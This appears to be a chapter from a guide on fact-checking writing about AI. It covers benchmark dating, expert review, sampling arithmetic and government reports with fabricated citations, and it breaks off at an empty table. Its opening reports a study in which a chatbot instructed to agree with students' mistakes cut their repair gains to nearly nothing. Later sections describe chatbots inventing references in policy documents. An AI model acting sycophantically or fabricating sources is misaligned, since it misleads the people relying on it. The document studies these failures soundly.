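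Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users even when they are mistaken. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two short programs that trained a prediction model. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. The student had help from a chatbot that endorsed mistaken ideas for one program, and from a chatbot that tended to correct them for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and they differed only in that the first was instructed to be sycophantic. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it.

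The researchers scored each repair as a share of the improvement that was possible:

improvement = (student's score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked the two chatbots a similar number of mistaken questions, relied on them to a similar degree, and rated them as equally helpful and reliable. Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice the sycophancy, and familiarity with the subject did not predict who noticed it. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

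All the participants were undergraduates, so the study can't show whether a machine learning researcher would have noticed. The sycophantic chatbot was also an extreme case. In the pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved similarly when users asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, because the users hadn't revealed a belief to agree with. A writer should therefore ask "What did this experiment measure?" rather than "This experiment proves that models can't plan, doesn't it?"

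*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides weak evidence that expertise protects people from an LLM's errors. It reports that experts are more likely than others to recognise and ignore an AI assistant's hallucinations. Participants answered timed certification questions about a business software product with an assistant's help. On questions where they used the standard assistant, novices scored 49%, intermediate users 56% and experts 68%. However, the analysis covered only 13 people, four of them experts, and the paper gives no count of hallucinations noticed or missed. The experts may have scored higher simply because they knew more answers.

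### Where expertise did not help enough

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, compared with a fall from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

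That system was simulated and gave no sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM that displayed passages from guidelines and textbooks beside its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the LLM's answer to each question, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

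In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians who judged that none of the passages supported the LLM kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept their answer in only 8 of 23.

These physicians did much the same thing as a writer who copies a passage beside a claim and compares the two. A passage about the right disease can seem to support a diagnosis without establishing it, and a passage about the right AI model can mislead a writer in the same way. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive. Some physicians may have believed the answer first and then judged its sources generously.

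Experts do catch some errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate instructional videos, then showed them an AI system's ratings, including 26 that the researchers had falsified by at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers told the experts to verify the ratings, not copy them. Across random pairs of one falsified and one sound rating, the experts agreed less with the falsified one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This was easier than checking a technical claim in a book, because the researchers used only errors that could be detected from the video itself.

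Experts may also not look for errors they weren't asked to find. Of the ten scientists Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched, only one set out to check an AI system's citations. The others found wrong citations only by chance.

Explanations from an LLM can help, but not reliably. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared ways to help people judge AI answers to questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. LLM-written explanations worked best, but participants who saw them corrected only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, while agreeing with 89.2% of its correct ones. By contrast, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of 18 studies, that explanations alone can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. One possible reason the results differ is that an LSAT question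 contains the text needed to test an explanation, whereas nothing on the page lets a reader test an account of how a language model works.

Blanchard and colleagues also find that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one study, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, and in one study it helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. Dates and test conditions belong near the top of any list of likely failures in writing about AI.

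### How a correct claim goes out of date

An LLM's built-in knowledge stops at a training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. Developers release the model months later, and people use it for months or years after that. If the model doesn't look anything up, it may describe an old result as current, even when a writer asks whether it still is. Searching helps only if the system finds the newest page and uses it over the many older ones.

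ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and discover the goal. The organisation that runs it, ARC Prize (2026), announced at the launch on 25 March 2026 that humans scored 100% and the leading AI models 0.26%. An LLM trained on text from that spring might write:

> Frontier AI models score under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, while humans score 100%.

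The source exists and supports the sentence. The claim was still current in May, since ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, but it was badly out of date by September.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Official setup at the time | 0.26% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Official setup at the time | 0.43% |
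| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted | 100% |

The setup, often called a harness, is the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that turning on these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

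ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup compares all models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Both are legitimate, but a writer has to say which one produced the number. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared that figure with a score of 7.8% from the standard setup. Part of the apparent progress therefore came from a change of software.

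The model's name and the setup don't fully describe the test, because scores also depend on how much reasoning effort the testers selected. GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels. Its 62.7% standard score and 99.9% adapted score come from different levels. At the highest level, the adapted score was 98.6%.

The scoring rules also changed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced two updates after launch, one of which made the human baseline less sensitive to unusually good performances. This can't plausibly explain a rise from 0.26% to 70.3%, but it is a reason not to treat the two scores as exactly comparable. Although people can solve every game, a typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

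To date a claim like this one, a writer can take five steps.

1. Find out when the researchers ran the test, which may be long before the paper or book that reports it came out.
2. Write down the exact model, the version of the test, the setup and any effort setting.
3. Open the test's own results page and look for newer entries. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November.
4. Look for a second score under different conditions. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's standard score of 70.3% in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).
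5. Put the date and conditions in the sentence, use the past tense, and repeat the third step just before publication.

The result might read: "In March 2026 the leading AI models scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models." Later results can make these sentences incomplete but not false.

A careless update can also overstate what AI can do. "AI can now solve ARC-AGI-3" would be wrong about many models. The same results page lists Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42% and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview at 0.17%, both in October.

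### ChatGPT's estimate of lost jobs

Adding a date to a number does not show whether the method behind it was sound. In October 2025, the minority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. The staff worked for Senator Bernie Sanders, the committee's ranking member. The report's main finding was that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, or about three fifths of the total.

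The staff had given ChatGPT federal descriptions of occupations and asked how far the technology could replace the people working in them. ChatGPT's estimates included 89% of fast-food and counter workers, 64% of accountants and 47% of truck drivers. The staff disclosed this method in the report, but a headline or a chatbot's summary can easily leave it out.

The figure appears in an official document, so a citation to it passes the checks on existence, wording and support. But the figure came from ChatGPT, which had not observed any employer replacing anyone. An LLM will usually produce a percentage when asked for one, and the precision of "64%" is not evidence that it is reliable.

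Researchers can use an LLM to rate jobs if they test the ratings. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate work tasks and compared the results. The ratings covered whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes, and the researchers did not present them as a forecast of job losses. Even reliable ratings would leave out what the technology costs, whether customers accept it, and whether cheaper work increases demand.

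An outsider could test the Senate figure by giving the same prompt to ChatGPT several times and then to another company's model. Widely different answers would show that the estimate is unstable, but similar answers would not show that it is right, because the models may have been trained on the same articles about automation. Testing the method on a past decade would not show that it is reliable either, since the model's training data probably includes what happened.

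A writer can still report the estimate if they explain in the same sentence where it came from: "Senate committee staff asked ChatGPT how many US jobs AI and automation could replace in ten years, and its answers added up to nearly 100 million." A writer who wants to use the number as evidence of what will happen needs a labour economist to assess the method, because an AI researcher may know what the models can do but not how employers will respond.

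### A factor of 1,000 in *Empire of AI*

Non-experts can catch some technical errors. For example, in *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents. Hao, who trained as an engineer and had covered AI for years, had not taken the number from a chatbot.

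Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who writes about AI's environmental effects, challenged the comparison on his blog in November 2025. The figure for the residents' water use was in cubic metres but had been read as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the comparison was 1,000 times too high. Hao acknowledged the mistake and corrected it.

A reader with no knowledge of data centres could have suspected the error from the sentence alone. If the centre used 1,000 times as much water as 88,000 people, it would use as much as 88 million people, and Chile has only about 20 million. One building is very unlikely to use more than four times as much water as all the country's households, so the obvious next step is to find the original figures and check their units.

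With the units corrected, the centre's water figure is roughly the amount the residents use. Masley's own estimate was about a fifth of that. The difference depends on whether one counts all the water the centre had permission to take or only what it would be likely to draw, which is a better question for a specialist than the conversion from litres.

Writers can check most large numbers about AI by converting the total into an amount per person, per day or per use and comparing it with something familiar. This catches errors of a factor of 100 or 1,000, but an estimate that is off by 30% will usually look reasonable.

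### Choosing a reviewer when experts disagree

Some claims need an expert to check them, but experts disagree about the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. A non-expert who asks only one of them to review a chapter on risk may get very different corrections depending on which one they ask.

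The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. how many other experts agree with each side;
3. what people who can assess expertise think of them, including through degrees and other credentials;
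4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Novices can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. He suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one repeatedly answers the other's objections and the other has no reply, that is some indirect evidence that the first knows more. The evidence is weak because an experienced debater can do this with a bad case, and it is weaker still when the exchange is in writing, since either side can now have an LLM draft a fluent reply to anything.

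Goldman shows that counting experts helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose expert X accepts a claim, and then expert Y accepts it too. Y's agreement should change the odds that the claim is true by this factor:

P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X agrees and the claim is false)

Suppose X has endorsed a claim. If Y would then agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, Y's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. If Y always follows X, Y would agree 100% of the time in both cases, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. A thousand signatures on an open letter may therefore represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgments.

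Counting expert opinions does not settle the question of AI risk. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey is now three years old, and test results in this field can go out of date in six months.

Credentials can help a writer rule out an unqualified reviewer, but not choose between three people who won the same prize. Reviewers' interests don't settle who is right either. Staff at AI companies often own shares in them, and some organisations that warn about AI depend on donors who share that concern. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, which removes one conflict of interest but doesn't make him right. A writer should ask every reviewer about employment, investments and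 funding. The answers are more often a reason to add a second reviewer than to reject the first.

A track record is more informative, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can check later. In Goldman's example, a novice who can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse can still go outside at the stated time and look. Some predictions about AI can be checked this way too. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need more moves than people even in games it solved. GPT-6 Astra then used fewer moves than the typical human solver on 96% of levels in the adapted setup. An outsider can see that the prediction failed and that ARC Prize reported the failure itself, which is a good sign in a reviewer.

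The main objection to Goldman's list is that a novice needs expertise to use it. The novice must identify people who can assess experts before consulting them, and must know which predictions were difficult to make before scoring a track record. The students in the sycophancy study had the simpler task of comparing two chatbots they had just used, yet they rated the misleading one as equally reliable.

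The objection is largely right for disputes about catastrophic risk, because nobody has a track record of predicting whether AI causes human extinction, and being right about test scores is a different skill. It is much weaker for narrower questions, because an outsider can find out whether someone has published on a particular benchmark, whether other researchers cite that work, and whether the person has corrected mistakes in public.

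A writer can send a chapter on AI risk to one qualified reviewer from each side and ask each whether it describes their own position accurately. Each reviewer also checks the evidence given for the other side, because they have a stronger motive to find flaws in it. The writer doesn't need to ask either reviewer who is right about AI risk. If both accept a factual claim, the writer can rely on it with more confidence. If they still disagree, the writer should say so in the book.

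### What to send, and what to cut

Few experts will check a whole manuscript for a stranger, but some will answer ten precise questions. For each question, the writer sends the copied passage, its date and the test conditions, and asks the expert to say what the passage shows before reading the draft sentence. An expert who sees a confident sentence first may accept it, as many of the physicians did. An expert asked only to "look this over" may also miss errors, since most of the scientists Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched did not check citations systematically.

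| Kind of claim | Question for the expert | If no expert is available |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, such as "because models choose one word at a time" | Does this experiment show the cause, or only the result? | Cut the cause and keep the result |
| A general limit or ability, such as "cannot plan ahead" | Which later results contradict this? | Name the models, task and date, and drop "cannot" |
| A comparison of two scores | Are the test version, scoring and setup the same? | Cut the comparison and give one score with its conditions |
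| A forecast or an estimate | Can this method support the conclusion? | Say who made it and how, or cut it |
| The writer's own calculation | Are these the right quantities to compare? | Recheck the units, and cut it if the inputs are unclear |

In the invented planning example, an outsider with no expert to consult would keep only the dated puzzle result and cut the general claim about planning, which they couldn't confirm. If a chapter goes on to argue that AI can't run a company because it can't plan, that argument has to go too, because it depends on the general claim.

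## Deciding how much of a text to check

A report on AI risk might make 300 claims. Finding the source of each one, copying out the passage and looking for newer results could easily take more than a week. Most outsiders don't have that much time and can't pay someone else to do the work, so they have to decide which claims to check and how far to trust the rest.

### What a machine check costs

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of writing a false article with the cost of fact-checking it. They asked seven LLMs for 5,880 deliberately false or misleading articles on subjects such as health and finance, then had an AI agent with web search check them. The writing costs are the model providers' actual charges. The researchers estimated the checking costs by pricing each web search at 2.5 cents, even if it found nothing, and adding a charge for the agent's reading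 and writing based on the length of its transcript.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Average of all seven | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio of checking cost to writing cost mostly reflects the price of the model that wrote the article. Grok's articles cost only 40% more to check than Gemini's, but an article cost about 33 times as much to write with Gemini as with Grok. A ratio of 169 therefore doesn't mean that a text is especially hard to check.

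Searching made up about two thirds of the checking cost, so a writer who already has the sources should pay less. The full 18 cents would pay for only 13 seconds of a freelancer's time at $50 an hour. But the agent could search only public information and couldn't settle claims that needed an expert or unpublished data.

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) tested a tool that finds the papers a manuscript cites, picks out the relevant passages and judges whether they support the claims. The median run took 11 minutes. The tool could open the full text of 57.6% of references overall and 86% in computer science. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time, and it was often too cautious, calling a claim partly supported when the annotator judged it fully supported. A person still has to obtain the papers the tool can't open and review its verdicts.

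### What a person's time costs

Comparing a claim with a passage is quick once someone has found the passage. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), annotators checking claims in AI-written summaries took 31 seconds per claim when the citation covered a long stretch of text, 14 seconds when it marked the relevant words, and 9 seconds when it marked a shorter span tied to that one claim.

Claims about data take longer. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked an article about the film industry with access to the dataset and four checking tools. They averaged 24.3 minutes for six verdicts, or about four minutes each, though describing their reasoning aloud probably slowed them down. The article contained two planted misleading claims, but seven people marked nothing as misleading.

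Three trials recorded the total hours spent fact-checking medical review articles drafted by ChatGPT 4.0. For each article, ChatGPT wrote one version using literature and an outline that people supplied, and another without being given either.

| Trial | ChatGPT alone (hours) | With human literature and outline (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review* | 8.35 | 7.08 |
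| *Using AI to Write a Review Article* | 27.12 | 7.43 |
| *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article* | 28.36, then abandoned | 11.00 |

In all three trials, checking took less time when people had chosen the sources, though finding the literature had taken them 14 to 45 hours. The model is old, and newer ones fabricate less outright, but they don't always make checking faster. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that newer models cite more cases per legal document, including less familiar ones that can take longer to verify.

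Good tools can save a trained reader a lot of time. In *FactReview* (2026), graduate students reviewing papers in their own research areas found 5.6 known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes without help. With a report from the FactReview tool, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. A non-expert would probably gain less, because they would be less able than the students to judge which of the tool's findings were right.

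### What ten random checks can find

Suppose a list has N items, b of them are bad, and a checker picks n at random. C(N, n) is the number of different samples of n items that the checker could draw. A sample with no bad items has to come entirely from the N − b good ones, and there are C(N − b, n) of those. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every bad item, so

chance of finding at least one bad item = 1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n)

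In a policy document with 6 bad references out of 67, checking ten references at random gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one bad one. The first reference drawn is good with probability 61/67. If it is, the next is good with probability 60/66, and so on down to 52/58 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.36, the probability that all ten are good. The Excel formula =1-HYPGEOM.DIST(0,10,6,67,FALSE) calculates the chance of finding at least one bad reference.

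The table repeats the calculation for two other cases. One is a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492, according to iAfrica. The other is İlter's audit of AI survey papers.

| List | Bad items | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | 6 of 67 | 64% | 26 |
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 42% | 53 |
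| AI survey papers | 13 of 9,012 | 1.4% | 1,854 |

The number of checks needed depends more on the share of bad items than on the length of the list. ENISA's list is seven times as long as the policy document's but needs only about twice as many checks. For long lists, a checker can use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses to estimate how much work it takes to certify AI output. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below q, a checker needs about 3/q checks with no failures. At that confidence level, showing that fewer than 1% of claims are bad takes about 300 clean checks, and ten clean checks can't rule out an error rate of one in four.

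Spot checks are least useful when a text has only one or two errors. According to CIDRAP's figures, the affected papers in the Lancet audit had about 1.4 fabricated references each. If a list has one bad reference, the chance of finding it equals the fraction of the references checked. The papers in that audit averaged about 51 references, so ten checks would find a single fabrication only 20% of the time. A 95% chance would take 49 checks, almost the whole list.

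### What a passed check is worth

A writer whose spot check finds nothing wants to know how likely it is that the whole text is sound. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this probability the Predictive Value of Pass (PVP). Their model assumes that a text is either reliable, with no false or unsupported claims, or unreliable, with a set number of them. If p is the probability that the text is reliable before anyone checks it, and m is the chance that an unreliable text passes, then

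PVP = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

Here m is the chance of missing every bad item, C(N − b, n) / C(N, n).

Imagine 100 short reports with ten claims each. Half are reliable, and the other half have two false claims each. A checker tests five random claims in every report. All 50 reliable reports pass, and so do about 11 of the unreliable ones, because both of their false claims are among the five the checker didn't test. A report that passes therefore has a 50 in 61 chance of being reliable, a PVP of 82%.

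If each report instead has 80 claims, still with two false ones in each unreliable report, checking five claims misses both false ones in about 44 of the 50 unreliable reports. The PVP falls to 50 in 94, or 53%, barely better than the 50% chance before the check. The 70 extra claims were all true, but they made the false ones harder to find. This is a particular problem with LLMs, which can add pages of accurate background in seconds.

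The decline is smaller if errors increase with length. Bańka and Chudziak found that when a fifth of the claims in unreliable texts were false, the PVP fell only from 82% to 76% as the number of claims rose from 10 to 80.

A writer can also use the formula to find the minimum number of checks:

1. Choose a target PVP. If publishing an unreliable report would do four times as much harm as publishing a reliable one would do good, the target is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.
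2. Estimate p, and decide how many false claims the check should guard against. Take p as 50% and b as 2.
3. Find the largest acceptable m, which is p × (1 − target) / ((1 − p) × target). Here it is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.
4. Increase n until m is no higher than that. With two false claims among 80, m = (80 − n)(79 − n) / (80 × 79). At 39 checks it is 0.26, and at 40 it is 0.247, so the minimum is 40.

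The same target takes 5 checks for a report with 10 claims and 150 for one with 300.

The answer depends heavily on p, which is a guess. If the writer thinks an AI-assisted draft has a 20% chance of being reliable, 40 clean checks out of a possible 80 raise that to only 50%. The model also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. Bańka and Chudziak's experiments used claims that were already correctly labeled, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well people find errors in real drafts.

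### Where random sampling misleads

Errors often cluster, so the formulas work if the checker draws every item at random from the whole text, but not if the checker reads only one chapter or the first ten references. Someone who picked one of the eight examined chapters of the Springer Nature book on generative AI at random would have had a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Averages across many documents can mislead for the same reason. In İlter's sample, 46 of the 50 papers had no fabricated references, but one had seven among its 336. At the average rate of 0.14%, that paper would be expected to have about 0.5. A reader who checked ten of its references at random would have only a 19% chance of finding any of the seven.

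Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A random sample is as likely to include a wrong publication year as a false accusation against a named researcher. If a report makes 300 claims and one is such an accusation, a random sample of 50 has only a 17% chance of including it. *Citation integrity in the AI era* suggests that medical journals could prioritize citations that support decisions such as who receives a transplant. In a report on AI risk, similar priorities would include claims about what a named person did and figures that support a recommendation.

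### A plan for 300 claims

A sensible plan is to check for the most harmful kinds of error throughout the text and check only a sample for the rest. The time estimates below assume that someone has already confirmed that every cited work exists. They allow ten minutes per quotation, as in the earlier estimate for a book, and six minutes per number, which is the four minutes from *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* plus two to open the source. The other two times are guesses, so the writer should time the first ten checks of each kind and adjust the estimates.

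| Kind of claim | In the report | Checked | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 30 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Numbers | 70 | 70 | 6 | 7 |
| Other claims about named people | 20 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Everything else | 180 | 50 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 170 | – | 27 |

At $50 an hour, this costs $1,350, not counting any expert's time. If a recommendation depends on a claim in the last group, the writer should check that claim and leave it out of the sampling. To choose the sample, the writer can list the remaining claims in a spreadsheet, give each a random number, sort by that number and take the first 50.

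If 9 of the 180 claims (5%) are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A checker who recognises only 70% of the bad claims they read has an 86% chance of finding one. Suppose the text was equally likely beforehand to contain nine bad claims or none. If a checker who recognises every bad claim finds none in the sample, there is a 95% chance that the whole text has none. If only two of the 180 claims are bad, even that checker has a 48% chance of finding at least one.

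The plan also needs a rule for failed checks. One possible rule is to check the whole text after finding a single error that would have required a public correction after publication. An invented source or a claim that its source contradicts would count, but a wrong page number would not. The rule also covers errors in the 120 claims that the checker tests in full, because a false quotation there casts doubt on how the writer prepared the rest.

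One bad claim in the sample of 50 is enough to justify a full check, because the best estimate is then that two or three of the other 130 are bad too, and the 95% upper limit is 13. The full check should start with claims from the same chapter, contributor or chatbot session as the bad one, where related errors are most likely. Checking all 130 takes another 26 hours and brings the total to 53 hours, or $2,650.

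Many reports would need the full check. At the rate Baethge and Jergas found in medical articles, the 180 claims would include about 15 serious errors, and the sample would almost certainly contain at least one. A writer should therefore plan for 53 hours unless they copied a supporting passage beside each claim while drafting. If they did, a second person can draw the sample to test that work independently. A writer who doesn't have the extra 26 hours can cut unchecked claims that the argument doesn't need, which saves 12 minutes per claim.

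## Signing off policy and consultancy reports about AI

A writer working alone knows which claims nobody has checked. A government report passes through officials, sometimes a contractor, then a department and a minister, and each can assume that someone else opened the sources. Several reports published in 2025 and 2026 went through this whole process and still cited works that don't exist.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

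South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote the country's draft National AI Policy. The policy built on a 2024 framework and several years of consultation with academics, companies and civil society. The 86-page draft proposed an AI ethics board, a National AI Commission and an insurance fund for cases where liability is hard to determine. Its reference list had 67 entries.

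SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March 2026, in a decision combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April and gave the public two months to respond.

Tyronne McCrindle directs Article One, an organisation that promotes public participation in government. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, he recounts that he was asking the minister, Solly Malatsi, for a longer comment period when someone told him that the reference list included a journal that doesn't exist. He looked more closely and identified six sources that seemed to be invented. When the minister's office wouldn't commit to an extension, he wrote back with what he had found.

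That was on 24 April, at almost the same time as the news site News24 published its own investigation. explain.co.za (2026) dates the News24 investigation to 24 April, but *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National* cites it as the work of Brederode and Moser and dates it to 25 April. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after its publication, and said that someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without verifying them.

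MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) reprints Article One's list. One entry is "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa", attributed to Babatunde and Mnguni in the *AI Policy Journal*. Others name real journals, such as *AI & Society*, so a checker would have had to search for the article itself. The six are numbers 5, 9, 10, 19, 22 and 56 in an alphabetical list, so anyone who started at the top would have reached three of them in the first ten entries. Searching for every title in the list, at two minutes each, would have taken a little over two hours.

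### The checks that nobody made

Malatsi and his officials explained themselves to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, two officials had by then acknowledged that ChatGPT was used to edit the document, which nobody had disclosed during the drafting. The department's internal checks had flagged nothing before News24 published its report.

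The minister had read the draft too. He told the broadcaster SABC that he had reviewed it many times and that "we missed this". *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that in September he said he had been "very, very robust" in his feedback from the first draft on. The headline of Whitehead's (2026) article, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, helps explain how he could still miss the problem, since a minister can argue hard about what a policy should do without opening any of its sources. The Cabinet then received a document that both the department and the minister had reviewed, so it had even less reason to check the sources.

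Each approval was genuine but covered something other than the references. Under Hardwig's rule, a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. For these six references, the chain ended with a chatbot or an official who had not opened the source.

The department has not fully explained where the references came from. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that they came from a Chilean document that officials had translated and used as background. When the chair asked whether the false references in the policy had really come from Chile, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way. All six titles mention South Africa, which would be odd for references in a Chilean document. It seems at least as likely that ChatGPT invented them, or adapted them from Chilean ones, while someone was using it to edit the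 text.

Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". It had already suspended two officials as a precaution, which is not a finding of guilt, and it hasn't named them. ITWeb reported that committee members worried the two could become scapegoats for weak oversight. Jordan-Dyani said the department intended to finish the process within 60 days, but it doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

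The government announced the policy's withdrawal before formally completing it. *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (SAnews, 2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June. *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (ITWeb, 2026) reports that the notice in the Government Gazette is dated 12 June and took effect on publication. The comment period had ended two days earlier, so the draft had officially remained open for comment for the whole period.

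In May the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. Van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026) reports that by late October the redraft was due before the Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that when a parliamentary committee asked about progress in November, officials replied that they had no mandate to brief it. The country will have lost about a year, though not all of that delay is due to the six false references, since the new review also covers the policy positions.

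### Who found the errors elsewhere

In a second South African case the same week, News24 found more than 100 fake references in a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the Cabinet had recently approved. The Department of Home Affairs suspended a chief director and a director, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026).

In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year plan for its schools that urged the ethical use of AI in education. Two weeks later, CBC News reported that at least 15 of the plan's sources did not exist. One was a film, supposedly from the National Film Board of Canada, whose citation matched a made-up example in a university's style guide. Whoever added the citation had not checked that the film existed. CBC did not establish that AI had supplied the references,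 though that is a plausible explanation.

The EU agency ENISA had the same trouble with two 2025 reports on security threats. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university, found 26 incorrect footnotes in one of them, and the magazine Der Spiegel reported it. ENISA acknowledged that AI had caused the errors. Its staff could have caught many of them by clicking the links.

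A department that pays a consultancy for a report may take the firm's quality control for granted. In 2025 Deloitte, one of the largest consultancies, delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that don't exist, and the Australian Financial Review published the story. Deloitte later confirmed that generative AI tools had produced errors in the citations. That November, The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a 526-page Deloitte report on the province's health workforce.

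| Report | Who wrote it | Who signed it off | Who found the errors | Time from release to exposure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
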